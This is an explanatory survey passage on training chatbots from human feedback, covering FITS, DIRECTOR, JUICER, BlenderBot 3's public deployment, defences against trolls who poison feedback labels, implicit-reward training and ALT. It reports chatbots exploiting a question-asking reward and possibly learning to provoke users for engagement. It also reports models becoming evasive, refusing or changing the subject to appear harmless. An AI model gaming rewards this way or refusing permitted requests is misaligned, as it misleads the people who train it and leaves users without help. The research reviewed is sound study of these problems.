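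| Training data | Weaker chatbot | Stronger chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Human conversations only | 49.5% | 69.9% |
| With unedited comments | 50.0% | 68.5% |
| With comments edited by six fixed rules | 49.9% | 68.8% |
| With comments rewritten by Feed2Resp | 51.3% | 76.0% |

The same comments made the stronger chatbot slightly worse when used in one form and much better when used in another. However, some of the improvement may have come from the generator rather than the comments. When a person wrote "you could have spoken about your favorite food", Feed2Resp produced "my favorite food is pasta", although nobody had mentioned pasta. The generator had already learned from a large amount of other text, and none of the comparisons included a generator that wrote replies without seeing the comments.

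Rewriting also introduced errors. In a sample of 200 comments, about 73% of the conversions were accurate. Feed2Resp turned an answer offering two options into "yes i like movies or no i hate movies." When a user asked for the Greek goddess of love and gave the answer as "venus" (the Roman name for Aphrodite), Feed2Resp added that Venus was a very good player with experience alongside the footballer Jürgen Klinsmann.

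### FITS: several kinds of feedback on the same replies

These studies used different chatbots and tests, so they can't show whether comments are more useful than labels or corrections. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) collected all three for the same conversations. Their dataset is called FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search).

Crowdworkers proposed 1,108 tasks for a chatbot, such as finding healthy recipes, choosing gravel for a driveway or listing child-friendly resorts in Nassau. Others then worked through the tasks, mostly with BlenderBot 2 or SeeKeR, two chatbots of about 3 billion parameters that search the internet. BlenderBot 2 writes its reply directly from the search results, whereas SeeKeR first writes out the relevant information and then composes a reply from it.

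After each reply, the crowdworker marked it as satisfactory or not. If it was unsatisfactory, they wrote a comment on what was wrong, picked the type of fault from a menu and supplied a correction to match. These are the numbers for the first training set:

| Type of fault | Correction | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Poor search query | A better query | 5,179 |
| Overlooked search results | The relevant passage | 6,875 |
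| Another fault | A better reply | 6,601 |
| None | None needed | 19,868 |

The chatbot then continued with the correction. Without this step, one bad search could have disrupted the rest of the conversation. FITS contains over 210,000 utterances in over 14,000 dialogues. Crowdworkers wrote half of the utterances, so the feedback covers about 105,000 chatbot replies.

Xu and colleagues used each kind of feedback differently. They fine-tuned the chatbots on the better replies, optionally together with replies that crowdworkers had marked as good. They used the fault-specific corrections to train individual parts of the chatbots. For example, they used better queries to train the part that writes queries. Like Hancock and colleagues, they trained the chatbots to predict each comment, and added a marker to distinguish comments from replies. They used the good/bad labels to train a reward model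 that reranks candidate replies, and also in a newer method called DIRECTOR.

### How DIRECTOR steers each word

Reranking can only choose among finished replies. DIRECTOR uses feedback while the chatbot is still writing. *DIRECTOR* (2022) derives the method from Bayes' rule:

P(next word | text so far, good) ∝ P(next word | text so far) × P(good | text so far and next word).

The first factor on the right is the language model's ordinary prediction. The second is a classifier's estimate of how likely the text is to still be good with the new word added. Suppose a chatbot has written the rude sourdough reply as far as "Try to remember this time,". The language model gives "genius" a probability of 0.6 and "friend" 0.2, while the classifier scores them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.18. If these were the only two options, the chance of "genius" would fall from 75% to 25%.

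Earlier methods ran a separate classifier on every possible next word, which was slow. DIRECTOR puts two output layers on one network, so a single pass produces both a probability and a score for each word in the vocabulary. Good replies train both layers, but bad replies train only the scoring layer, so the chatbot can learn from bad replies without learning to write them.

In FITS, each label applies to a whole reply, so the useful words in a bad reply also become negative examples. The classifier can separate useful words from faulty ones only by comparing many replies.

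### What each kind of feedback achieved

Crowdworkers chatted with the retrained chatbots and judged each reply. The percentages are the shares of replies they considered good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good/bad labels, with reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Good/bad labels, with DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
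| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Fault-specific corrections | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Fault-specific corrections and labels, with DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

For SeeKeR, every gain in the table is statistically significant at the 5% level except the two points from comments.

Fault-specific corrections worked better than corrected replies alone, and the remaining faults suggest why. The share of BlenderBot 2's replies with a poor search query fell from 12.1% to 8.4%, but the share that overlooked useful results rose from 18.6% to 20.8%. Both faults became less common in SeeKeR, which has a separate step for selecting information. Detailed feedback seems most useful when the chatbot has a part that can be trained on it.

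This advantage might not carry over to criteria such as niceness. The FITS tasks depended on search, and two of the three faults on the menu concerned search. A crowdworker who found a reply curt would have had to choose "some other issue" and write a politer version. As with any preference pair, it would take a comment to show that tone was the problem.

Training on comments raised BlenderBot 2's average final rating for whole conversations from 3.09 to 3.22 out of 5. Training DIRECTOR on labels left the average at 3.07, despite the larger share of good replies. Combining fault-specific corrections with labels gave both the highest average rating, 3.38, and the largest share of good replies.

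The feedback also helped a much larger model, the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3. It was trained partly on FITS data from the small chatbots and gave good replies 64.8% of the time. OPT-175B, the language model it was based on, reached 43.0% when the researchers showed it a few examples instead of training it further. BlenderBot 3 was also trained on other conversations, so FITS can't account for all of the difference.

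### Did the comments contain too little, or did training waste them?

Xu and colleagues suggest that comments are a less clear signal than corrected replies, because so much depends on how people phrase their comments. But they don't rule out that a better method would get more from the comments.

Training on comments improved BlenderBot 2 by 3.8 points and training on corrected replies improved it by 7.1, even though there should have been nearly three times as many comments. Crowdworkers found fault with 18,655 replies in the first training set and were supposed to comment on each one. The comparison somewhat favors corrected replies, since the training on them could also include replies marked as good.

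However, labels used with DIRECTOR raised SeeKeR's score by 6.2 points, three times as much as comments did, even though a label records only whether a reply was good. The comments contained at least as much information as labels about the bad replies, because a complaint about a reply shows that the person disliked it. A developer could have derived the labels from the comments and trained DIRECTOR on those. Training a chatbot to predict comments therefore failed to use even the simplest information in them.

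The Feed2Resp results support this explanation, since Feed2Resp changed only the form of the comments. But the method can't be the whole problem, because some comments, such as "You are talking nonsense!", show that a reply was bad but give no clue to a better one.

### JUICER: correcting bad replies with the help of comments

In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) tried to make better use of the FITS comments with a system called JUICER. They kept all the comments, but kept labels and corrected versions for only 20% of the chatbot's replies. This is closer to real use, where people complain in conversation more readily than they fill in forms.

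JUICER first trains two models on the labelled 20%. The satisfaction classifier classifies replies as good or bad. The reply corrector takes the conversation, the bad reply and the comment as input and generates a better reply. In one of the paper's examples, a user who likes watermelons objects to a sudden change of topic and suggests going back to fruit, "perhaps fruit drinks". In a suitable correction, the chatbot says that it likes watermelons too and that they taste great in drinks.

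The classifier then labels the remaining 80% of the replies. For each bad reply, the corrector generates 60 candidate rewrites, and the classifier picks the best or rejects them all. The researchers then retrain BlenderBot 2 on the good replies and the corrections.

To avoid training on guesses, JUICER uses only comments that seem specific enough to act on. Shi and colleagues identify these by measuring how similar in meaning each comment is to the chatbot's next message. If the two are close, the chatbot was probably able to follow the advice. They want to keep comments like the one about fruit and drop ones like "You are talking nonsense!", though the dropped comments can still help the classifier.

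The classifier's accuracy rose from about 75% to about 95% when it was given the user's next message, which confirms that the labels could largely be recovered from the comments. The corrector also did better with comments. This comparison is more direct evidence than Feed2Resp provides, because both versions of the corrector could draw on the same general knowledge of language.

Shi and colleagues report that adding the corrected replies improved the final chatbot more than training on human corrections alone. Using the bad replies as well, through DIRECTOR, improved it further. JUICER gets more use out of human corrections but does not replace them, because it needs some to train its corrector. Choosing among the 60 candidates is also a weak point, because nobody has responded to them and the classifier has to judge them without the response that made it so accurate. Two later projects,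 ILF and HelpSteer3, also used written critiques to revise answers.

The 95% figure partly reflects the way Xu and colleagues collected FITS. Crowdworkers had to write a comment whenever a reply was bad, so the classifier mainly had to distinguish complaints from ordinary messages. Members of the public don't have to comment on bad replies. On 923 replies from BlenderBot 3's public conversations, including the user's next message raised the classifier's score only from 65 to 71 out of 100, on a measure that counts both missed and false detections. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) later trained on public conversations without added labels, using clues such as the length and sentiment of users' messages.

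## BlenderBot in public use: trolls and users' reactions

Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot released in 2016 with the persona of a teenage girl, is a well-known example of what can go wrong when developers try to learn from the public. Some members of the public set out to teach it bad behaviour, and The Telegraph reported that Microsoft had deleted it after it became a "Hitler-loving sex robot" within 24 hours.

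### Feedback from volunteers

In August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on a public website. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that paid crowdworkers, like those who produced the FITS data, may not ask for what ordinary users want. Visitors agreed to let Meta release their conversations for research, but they could untick a box to exclude a conversation.

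Users could give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, the kind of rating OpenAI later used in training ChatGPT. A thumbs down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or something else. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, which let the user write a comment.

None of this changed the chatbot straight away. Meta planned to train new versions on large batches of stored conversations, so its researchers could inspect and filter the data first. A safety classifier also checked the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, and the chatbot changed the subject if either looked unsafe.

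Most replies received no rating. In early figures for the largest model, users liked 4% of replies and disliked about 3%. Shuster and colleagues had some of the rated replies from a smaller version judged by three crowdworkers, who agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. But a reply counted as disliked if any of the three disliked it, which made it easier to agree with a dislike than with a like. The two figures therefore don't show that dislikes were more reliable.

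### Judging the label or judging the user

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, divide users into helpers, who give honest feedback, and trolls, who don't. To measure the damage trolls can do, they took messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe and assigned about ten to each simulated user. They then changed the trolls' labels and trained a small safety classifier on 200 messages from equal numbers of helpers and trolls. A developer could use such a classifier to decide which replies a chatbot should learn from.

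The defences start with cross-validation. The researchers divide the labelled messages into parts, train a classifier on all but one part, and use it to predict the labels in the part left out. They repeat this until they have a prediction for every message. A per-example defence then removes or flips each label that disagrees with the prediction. A per-user defence removes everything from a user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.

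Suppose a user marks these four replies as safe (the replies and numbers are invented):

| Reply | Predicted chance that it is toxic | Trust in the label "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| "Shut up, idiot." | 95% | 0.05 |
| "Nobody would miss you." | 80% | 0.20 |
| "I made soup today." | 5% | 0.95 |
| "You're quite articulate, for someone like you." | 45% | 0.55 |

A per-example defence removes the first two labels but keeps the last, because the classifier narrowly misses the veiled insult. A per-user defence with a limit of, say, 40% disagreement removes all four, including the correct label for the soup. Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which scores each label as

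α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other labels).

With α at 0.5, the label on the veiled insult scores 0.475, because the user's other labels average only 0.40. If the developer removes every label below 0.5, that one is removed, while the soup label, at about 0.61, stays. A user's good record can also keep a wrong label in the data. If someone whose other labels average 0.90 had labeled the veiled insult "safe", that label would score about 0.73 and stay.

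The most successful defence overall was a combination that removes the worst users entirely and then removes individual suspicious labels from everyone else. These are the classifier's error rates on correctly labelled messages:

| Users in the training data | No defence | Per-example removal | User and example removal | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
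| Half ordinary trolls, who flip 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Half "master" trolls, who do the same with harder messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Half "safe" trolls, who call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Half "unsafe" trolls, who call everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Half "lazy" trolls, who mostly answer at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Half "gaslight" trolls, who call subtle abuse safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

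With ordinary trolls, removing only whole users left an error rate of 23%, which is worse than removing individual examples. A fifth of these trolls' labels were correct, and the method discarded those too.

Safe trolls do a lot of damage with few wrong labels. Only about one message in ten in the source data was unsafe, so a troll who labels every message safe is right about nine times out of ten. But the errors are all on unsafe messages, so if half the users are safe trolls, roughly half of the classifier's few examples of abuse are labeled safe.

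No defence helped against gaslight trolls. They supply only abuse without obvious swear words, and no helper in the simulation labels such messages correctly, so little in the training data contradicts the trolls' labels. Per-example removal caught only 12% of their labels, and 71% of the labels it removed came from helpers.

Ju and colleagues also tested their approach on 527 real messages that users had sent to BlenderBot 3. Bad messages were easier to find when they took each user's other messages into account. This shows that users who send bad messages tend to send several, but the test didn't examine whether they also rate replies dishonestly.

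### What a consistent liar reveals

A user who always gives the wrong answer is as informative as one who is always right, provided someone can tell them apart. Ilagan (2023) uses this in *Learning to love diligent trolls* to recover correct labels instead of removing bad ones.

Suppose one message in ten is unsafe, and a troll flips 95% of labels. If this troll calls a message safe, the chance that it is unsafe rises from 10% to 68%. Another troll answers at random 95% of the time and honestly otherwise. If that troll calls a message unsafe, the chance that it is unsafe rises only to 11%.

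To find out how each user behaves, Ilagan has several users label the same messages. Latent class analysis, a statistical method, then sorts the messages into two groups and estimates how often each user labels messages in each group "safe". It uses only the labels, not the text, so it needs far less computation than repeatedly training a classifier. The method doesn't identify which group is safe, so Ilagan assumes the larger one is.

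In simulations with 50 users and five labels per message, the method remained highly accurate even when 90% of users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels. A majority vote would have adopted the trolls' answers. When 90% of users answered mostly at random, however, the method did badly, sometimes worse than a majority vote. Ju and colleagues found random trolls relatively easy to handle, but half of the users in their study were helpers, which left a reliable signal in the data.

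Ilagan's method can't use the labels from some trolls. A safe troll gives every message the same label, so the labels carry no information, and the statistical model can't include anyone who has used only one of the two labels. The assumption about the larger group could also fail in a small batch of mostly unsafe messages. Real users would have to label other people's conversations, which raises privacy concerns. Ilagan did not compare the method directly with Ju and colleagues' defences.

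### BlenderBot 3x and the quality of public feedback

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) used the public conversations to train BlenderBot 3x. The full collection contained over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. The researchers classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this measure, about 30% of participants held adversarial conversations and the rest held ordinary ones.

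Crowdworkers judged 83% of the chatbot's messages to be good, but only 66% of the users' messages. In adversarial conversations, the figure for users fell to 46%. Publicity may have contributed to users' lower scores. After the launch, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive, whereas an earlier, small advertised trial had attracted much less hostility.

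Xu and colleagues don't give a single figure for unusable feedback, but they did have crowdworkers judge samples of the replies that users had rated:

| User's feedback on the reply | Number of replies | Share that crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Liked | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
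| Disliked for another reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |

Weighting these percentages by the number of replies suggests that crowdworkers would contradict about 10% of likes, 49% of dislikes and 30% of all ratings. Some of that 30% is still usable, because the user knew what they had wanted from the chatbot, while the crowdworker had to guess from a transcript. Dislikes also carried information, since replies without a rating were good far more often than disliked ones.

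Sabotage seems to explain little of the disagreement. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81% of the replies that users liked and only 36% of those that users called off topic, so even people who were rude to the chatbot often rated it honestly. Xu and colleagues also trained a reward model on the public ratings and tested it against crowdworkers' judgements. Removing users whose ratings often disagreed with the model's predictions raised its accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on about 23,000 crowdworker annotations instead of 94,000 public ratings raised it to 88.8%, although a test based on crowdworkers' judgements favours crowdworker data.

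In trials with a smaller model, training directly on the public ratings brought no significant gain. Imitating users' messages made the chatbot worse. A better method was to train a reward model first and use it to label all the chatbot's past replies, including the vast majority that nobody had rated.

For BlenderBot 3x, the researchers labelled replies as good or bad with a reward model trained on public ratings, crowdworkers' annotations and existing safety data. They trained the chatbot to produce the good replies. For the bad ones, they used a method called Cringe loss, which makes each word in the reply less likely relative to another word the chatbot was also likely to produce. They then generated more replies with the new chatbot, labelled them and trained again, for three rounds in all.

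Crowdworkers called 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Public users liked 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's replies, up from 2.12% for BlenderBot 3, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%. Likes therefore rose from about 57% to 71% of the replies that users rated. Conversations with the public made these gains possible, but paid crowdworkers provided much of the judgement about which replies were good.

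Crowdworkers also found fewer inappropriate replies, 0.4% instead of 1.3%. This test used only conversations that the researchers considered safe. A general reward for good replies was not enough for harder conversations. In the most adversarial ones, the smaller model gave safe replies 64% of the time before training with this reward and 60% afterwards. The reward model covered many qualities besides safety, and some of the replies it labelled good may have been unsafe.

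Xu and colleagues therefore trained the smaller model to answer unsafe conversations with a suggestion to change the subject. When they used one fixed sentence, the model became over 99% safe but produced the sentence far too often, and the share of its replies that the reward model approved fell to 40%. Anthropic's early assistants had learned the same kind of evasiveness. Xu and colleagues solved the problem by mentioning the topic in the suggestion and penalising the model for changing the subject in harmless conversations. The model stayed over 99% safe, and the approval rate recovered to about 90%. The classifier used to measure safety had also helped to select the training examples, so the safety figures probably overstate the improvement.

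### Rewarding laughter and good moods

Because so few users press a button, researchers have also tried to infer approval from what people type. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) let people chat with over 40 small chatbots and collected about 46,000 pairs of messages and replies. They computed 30 possible signs of a good conversation, such as laughter, positive sentiment and similarity between the two speakers' wording. They kept the signs that were higher for upvoted replies, and conversation length was not among them.

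Jaques and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning to avoid another Tay. With this method, the chatbot learns from a fixed record of past conversations. Developers can filter the record beforehand and test the chatbot before anyone else talks to it. Jaques and colleagues, for example, removed messages containing profanity.

The chatbot can't try out new replies on people, so it has to estimate the value of replies that are missing from the record. Some of these estimates will be much too high by chance, and training tends to select those replies because it favors the highest estimated value. One chatbot trained this way learned to exploit a reward for asking questions and produced lines such as "where did you say to me?"

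Jaques and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep the chatbot close to a model trained on ordinary dialogue. They also estimated each reply's value several times, with random parts of the network switched off, and used the lowest estimate. For example, a familiar reply might get estimates of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and an unfamiliar one 0.5, 1.2 and 5.0. Although the unfamiliar reply has the higher average, training steers the chatbot toward the familiar one because its lowest estimate is higher.

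The resulting chatbots drew more laughter and positive sentiment from 80 new users than the original dialogue model did, but the users rated them lower. The chatbot that drew the most positive reactions scored a total of 11.3 on five seven-point scales, which included quality and empathy, while the original model scored 16.0. The trained chatbots repeated themselves more, perhaps because they had learned only a narrow range of successful remarks from the limited data.

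The researchers also trained separate chatbots on single rewards. The one rewarded for its own cheerfulness drew the most positive reactions of the eight but had the lowest quality rating, 1.9 out of 7. Users may respond warmly to a friendly remark without thinking the conversation is good. Jaques and colleagues conclude that implicit signals work better than votes, but their evidence is weak. The chatbot trained on users' positive sentiment scored 2.60 for quality and the one trained on votes scored 2.53, each with a margin of error of about half a point.

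An earlier version of the work, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), also included rewards for longer conversations and more typing by the user. Laughter, which the researchers measured by counting each "ha", was extremely rare. The chatbot that got users to type the most did not have the highest quality rating.

### Enjoyment or an argument

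Pang and colleagues tested similar signals on 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot's public conversations. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict from a reply how the user would react, then used it to rerank 20 candidate replies to each message. Crowdworkers compared 200 of the top-ranked replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked them for undesirable behaviour.

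| Reaction that counted as approval | Lead over the original chatbot | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any further message | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive sentiment, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joy, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The lead is the percentage of comparisons the new reply won minus the percentage it lost. Rewarding joy halved the share of controversial replies, and rewarding either joy or positive sentiment made unfriendly ones less common. Rewarding replies that drew any further message made replies more controversial without making people prefer them. Rewarding those that drew long messages gave the biggest lead, but unfriendly replies rose from 9% to 12.5%. With 200 replies per signal, that is only seven more and could be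 chance.

A user may write a long message because they are happily describing their holiday or because they are listing the chatbot's mistakes. Pang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot trained to get another message may learn to provoke people, because angry users are likely to reply. Xu and colleagues' data fit this explanation, since adversarial conversations averaged 25 messages and ordinary ones 22. A good answer can also end a conversation because the user has what they came for.

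A cheerful response can also mislead. In the sourdough example, the user replies to the wrong advice with six pleased-sounding words of thanks, and to the correct advice with "feed it how much?", which is too short to count. Pang and colleagues' joy signal would probably reward the wrong advice and treat the correct advice as a failure. The signal also ignores the request for quantities, whereas the later RLHI method learns from such requests. Pang and colleagues raise another problem with avoiding controversy: a chatbot that always steers towards happy responses may discourage people from discussing an injustice or a bad day.

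## ALT: training on phrases such as "nontoxic" and "very helpful"

The chatbots trained on FITS comments learned to predict what a person would say after a reply. In ALT, short for "alignment with textual feedback", the model is given the feedback first and learns to write a reply that fits it. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on toxic language, summaries and dialogue in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024).

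Most of the verdicts were short phrases, such as "nontoxic" or "Harmless and very helpful", and no person wrote any of them. For toxicity, the researchers converted scores from Perspective API, a free Google service that rates how toxic a text is. For summaries, they used a reward model that others had trained on human preferences. For dialogue, they had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, write the verdicts. Human opinion influenced the verdicts only indirectly, through these systems' training data and, for dialogue, through ten labelled sample replies in the instructions to GPT-3.5.

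### Why a label in front of a text changes what follows

A language model always makes an implicit guess about the kind of text it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this as

P(next word | text) = Σ_f P(next word | text, f) × P(f | text),

where f is the kind of text. Suppose a model has read the start of a bad-tempered forum post and thinks it 70% likely that the post is abusive. If abusive posts continue with an insult half the time and civil ones 1% of the time, the chance of an insult is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 35%. A model that has trained on labelled text doesn't have to guess f. Given the label "civil", it should produce an insult only 1% of the time, however bad-tempered the opening.

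The idea is older than ALT. CTRL, a language model from 2019, used codes for the source of a text, such as the name of a Reddit forum. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Faal, Schmitt and Yu, 2022) describes how other researchers had put "toxic" or "nontoxic" in front of training texts and then asked the model for "nontoxic" ones.

ALT most closely resembles Quark, a method that Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) tested on toxicity, sentiment and repetition. Quark samples text from the model, scores it and sorts it by score into equal groups, usually five. It marks each group with a special token whose meaning the model learns only through training. ALT replaces these tokens with phrases that the model already understands to some degree.

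Both methods train on bad text as well as good. Lu and colleagues tried training on only the best fifth. This lowered their main toxicity score from 0.194 to 0.115, but the variety of the text, measured by the number of different word pairs relative to its length, fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect the model overfitted to a small set of approved texts. With labels, the model can learn ordinary language from all five groups, and the label determines which group it imitates.

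ALT puts its phrase in the same stream of text as the user's words, so a long or hostile conversation may outweigh it. Castillo and colleagues instead build conditioning into a model's initial training, using 844 features that describe the upcoming text. A separate network processes these features, and the conversation cannot alter that network's output.

### One prompt through two rounds

For the toxicity test, Abadal Lloret and colleagues used GPT-2-large, a 2019 language model, and RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings taken from web pages. In the first round, the model continues each opening without any phrase. Perspective API scores each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the system sorts the continuations by score. The most toxic fifth get the phrase "very toxic", and the others get "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". The system then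 trains the model to produce each continuation when given its phrase and the opening.

From the second round on, the system puts "nontoxic" in front of every opening when it samples. It adds the new continuations to the pool, sorts the pool and trains again. Here is an invented example with one opening, "My neighbour drummed all night, so I", and five continuations per round. (The real system sorts the continuations of many openings together.)

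| Continuation | Score | Phrase in round 1 | Phrase in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "told the stupid pig to drop dead." | 0.92 | very toxic | very toxic |
| "called him an idiot." | 0.78 | toxic | very toxic |
| "taped 'shut up' to his door." | 0.50 | medium toxic | toxic |
| "hid his damn drumsticks." | 0.48 | – | toxic |
| "smashed his crappy snare." | 0.45 | slightly toxic | medium toxic |
| "told him he was selfish." | 0.30 | nontoxic | medium toxic |
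| "moaned about him to everyone." | 0.20 | – | slightly toxic |
| "gave up on sleep." | 0.06 | – | slightly toxic |
| "asked him to stop at ten." | 0.04 | – | nontoxic |
| "bought earplugs." | 0.03 | – | nontoxic |

"Nontoxic" therefore means "in the least toxic fifth of the samples so far". The remark about selfishness counts as nontoxic in the first round because the other four are worse. In the second round it becomes "medium toxic", though its wording and score are the same, and the remark about giving up on sleep counts as "slightly toxic". The moving standard is useful for training because there is always a least toxic fifth to imitate, but a developer can't take "nontoxic" to mean that a text is harmless.

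For an opening x, a phrase f and a continuation y, training minimises the average of

−log p_new(y | x, f) + β × KL(p_start ‖ p_new) − α × H(p_new).

The first term is the usual penalty for assigning the text a low probability. The second measures how far the new model, which is given the phrase, has moved from the starting model, which is not. H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over different words, and subtracting it rewards variety. In the toxicity test, β was 0.05 and α was 0.06.

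Suppose the starting model gives "asked" and "insulted" equal probability as the next word, and the text labelled "nontoxic" has "asked". If the new model raises "asked" to 90%, the first term falls from 0.69 to 0.11. The KL term adds 0.03 and the reward for variety shrinks by 0.02, so the total penalty still falls substantially. But at 99.9%, the total penalty would be higher than at 90%, because this KL term grows large when the new model almost rules out a word that the starting model would often have used.

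Abadal Lloret and colleagues found that the KL term mattered in the toxicity test, because without it the model could get low toxicity scores by writing gibberish. They left the term out of the other two tests, where the models had already been fine-tuned for the task, and reported no loss of fluency.

### A reduction of 62%, or of 45%

To test the trained model, the researchers gave it 10,000 new openings that Perspective API had rated as nontoxic and sampled 25 short continuations of each. "Average maximum toxicity" is the toxicity score of the most toxic continuation of each opening, averaged over all the openings. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, so lower figures usually mean more fluent writing.

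| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Openings with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large, no further training | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark, as published | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |
| Quark, re-scored | 0.148 | 1.8% | 12.5 |
| ALT | 0.082 | 0.4% | 12.3 |

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. Abadal Lloret and colleagues report that ALT's toxicity score was 62% lower than PPO's (0.082 compared with 0.218). However, Lu and colleagues obtained the PPO score between January and May 2022, while the ALT score dates from late 2023, and Google changed the scoring API in between. The two Quark rows show that the newer API gave the same model a score about a quarter lower.

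The fair comparison is with re-scored Quark, and ALT's score is about 45% lower. If PPO's score had fallen by the same proportion as Quark's, ALT's lead over PPO would be about 50%, but changes to the API do not affect all models equally. The researchers also tested the models on short-story openings, where ALT scored 0.113 and Quark 0.193. That Quark figure matches the one published in 2022, so it probably comes from the older API too.

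Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) had already warned about this problem in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. When they re-scored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of openings rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also re-scored the output of 37 models in HELM, a widely used benchmark that was about six months old. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd without any change to its text. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to re-score every text they compare, including other people's.

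Even the 45% may not come entirely from using words. Abadal Lloret and colleagues conclude that replacing Quark's tokens with phrases is enough to improve the results. This is plausible because GPT-2 already associates "very toxic" with certain kinds of language but has to learn the meaning of a new token from scratch. However, Quark's published formula has no entropy term, so the two methods may have differed in more than their labels.

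All these figures also come from the system that supplied the training labels. Abadal Lloret and colleagues did not ask people whether ALT's text was less toxic. Lu and colleagues did ask people about Quark, and write that raters found it less toxic than every alternative, but their own figures are less clear. On the RealToxicityPrompts openings, raters judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%. Quark also tied with a version of GPT-2 given extra training on nontoxic text, although the API's average maximum toxicity scores were 0.196 for Quark and 0.428 for that version. The API scores reflect the worst of 25 attempts, which raters comparing individual texts would rarely see, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on how much of the improvement a reader would notice.

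### "Harmless and very helpful", according to GPT-3.5

For dialogue, the researchers used opening messages from Anthropic's HH dataset and a chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 labeled each of the chatbot's replies with one of four phrases: "Harmful", "Harmless and not helpful", "Harmless and helpful" or "Harmless and very helpful". In each of 20 rounds, the chatbot wrote 20 replies to each of about 2,000 messages and trained on up to two replies per phrase. By the end, the number of replies labeled "Harmless and very helpful" had risen by 49%, and the number labeled "Harmful" had fallen by 50%.

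The chatbot also produced fewer harmful replies than a public model trained with DPO and was nearly as helpful. But the DPO model was a weak baseline, since more than 70% of its replies ran to the length limit.

The more interesting comparison is with SteerLM (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a method developed at NVIDIA that puts numerical scores for qualities such as helpfulness and humour in front of a reply. Users can set these scores, whereas RLHF fixes the balance between qualities during training. Abadal Lloret and colleagues adapted SteerLM by converting GPT-3.5's four phrases into strings of scores, so that "Harmless and very helpful" became "harmful:0,helpful:2". Both chatbots received the same information.

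The chatbot trained on numbers produced fewer harmful replies than before training, but no more helpful ones. It had become less harmful by becoming less helpful, for instance by refusing to answer or changing the subject. Anthropic's early assistants had done the same. The chatbot trained on phrases learned to distinguish "helpful" from "very helpful", and its replies shifted towards "very helpful".

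This is some evidence that feedback works better as words than as numbers, but the numerical version may simply have broken down. When a user asked what to put in their sister's shampoo bottle as a prank, the chatbot trained on numbers answered that the sister was "not actually a person who is living in the world". Its perplexity was also far higher than ALT's. Unlike this version, the original SteerLM learns to predict the scores from human ratings and trains mainly on existing conversations, not on repeated samples from the chatbot. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that nothing in the original method checks that replies match the requested scores, so NVIDIA's researchers have since revised it to generate several replies and favour those that match.

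ALT's reply to the shampoo question was not good either. The user wanted an idea for a prank, but the reply, though kind in tone, expressed sympathy for a difficult situation and asked the user to say more.

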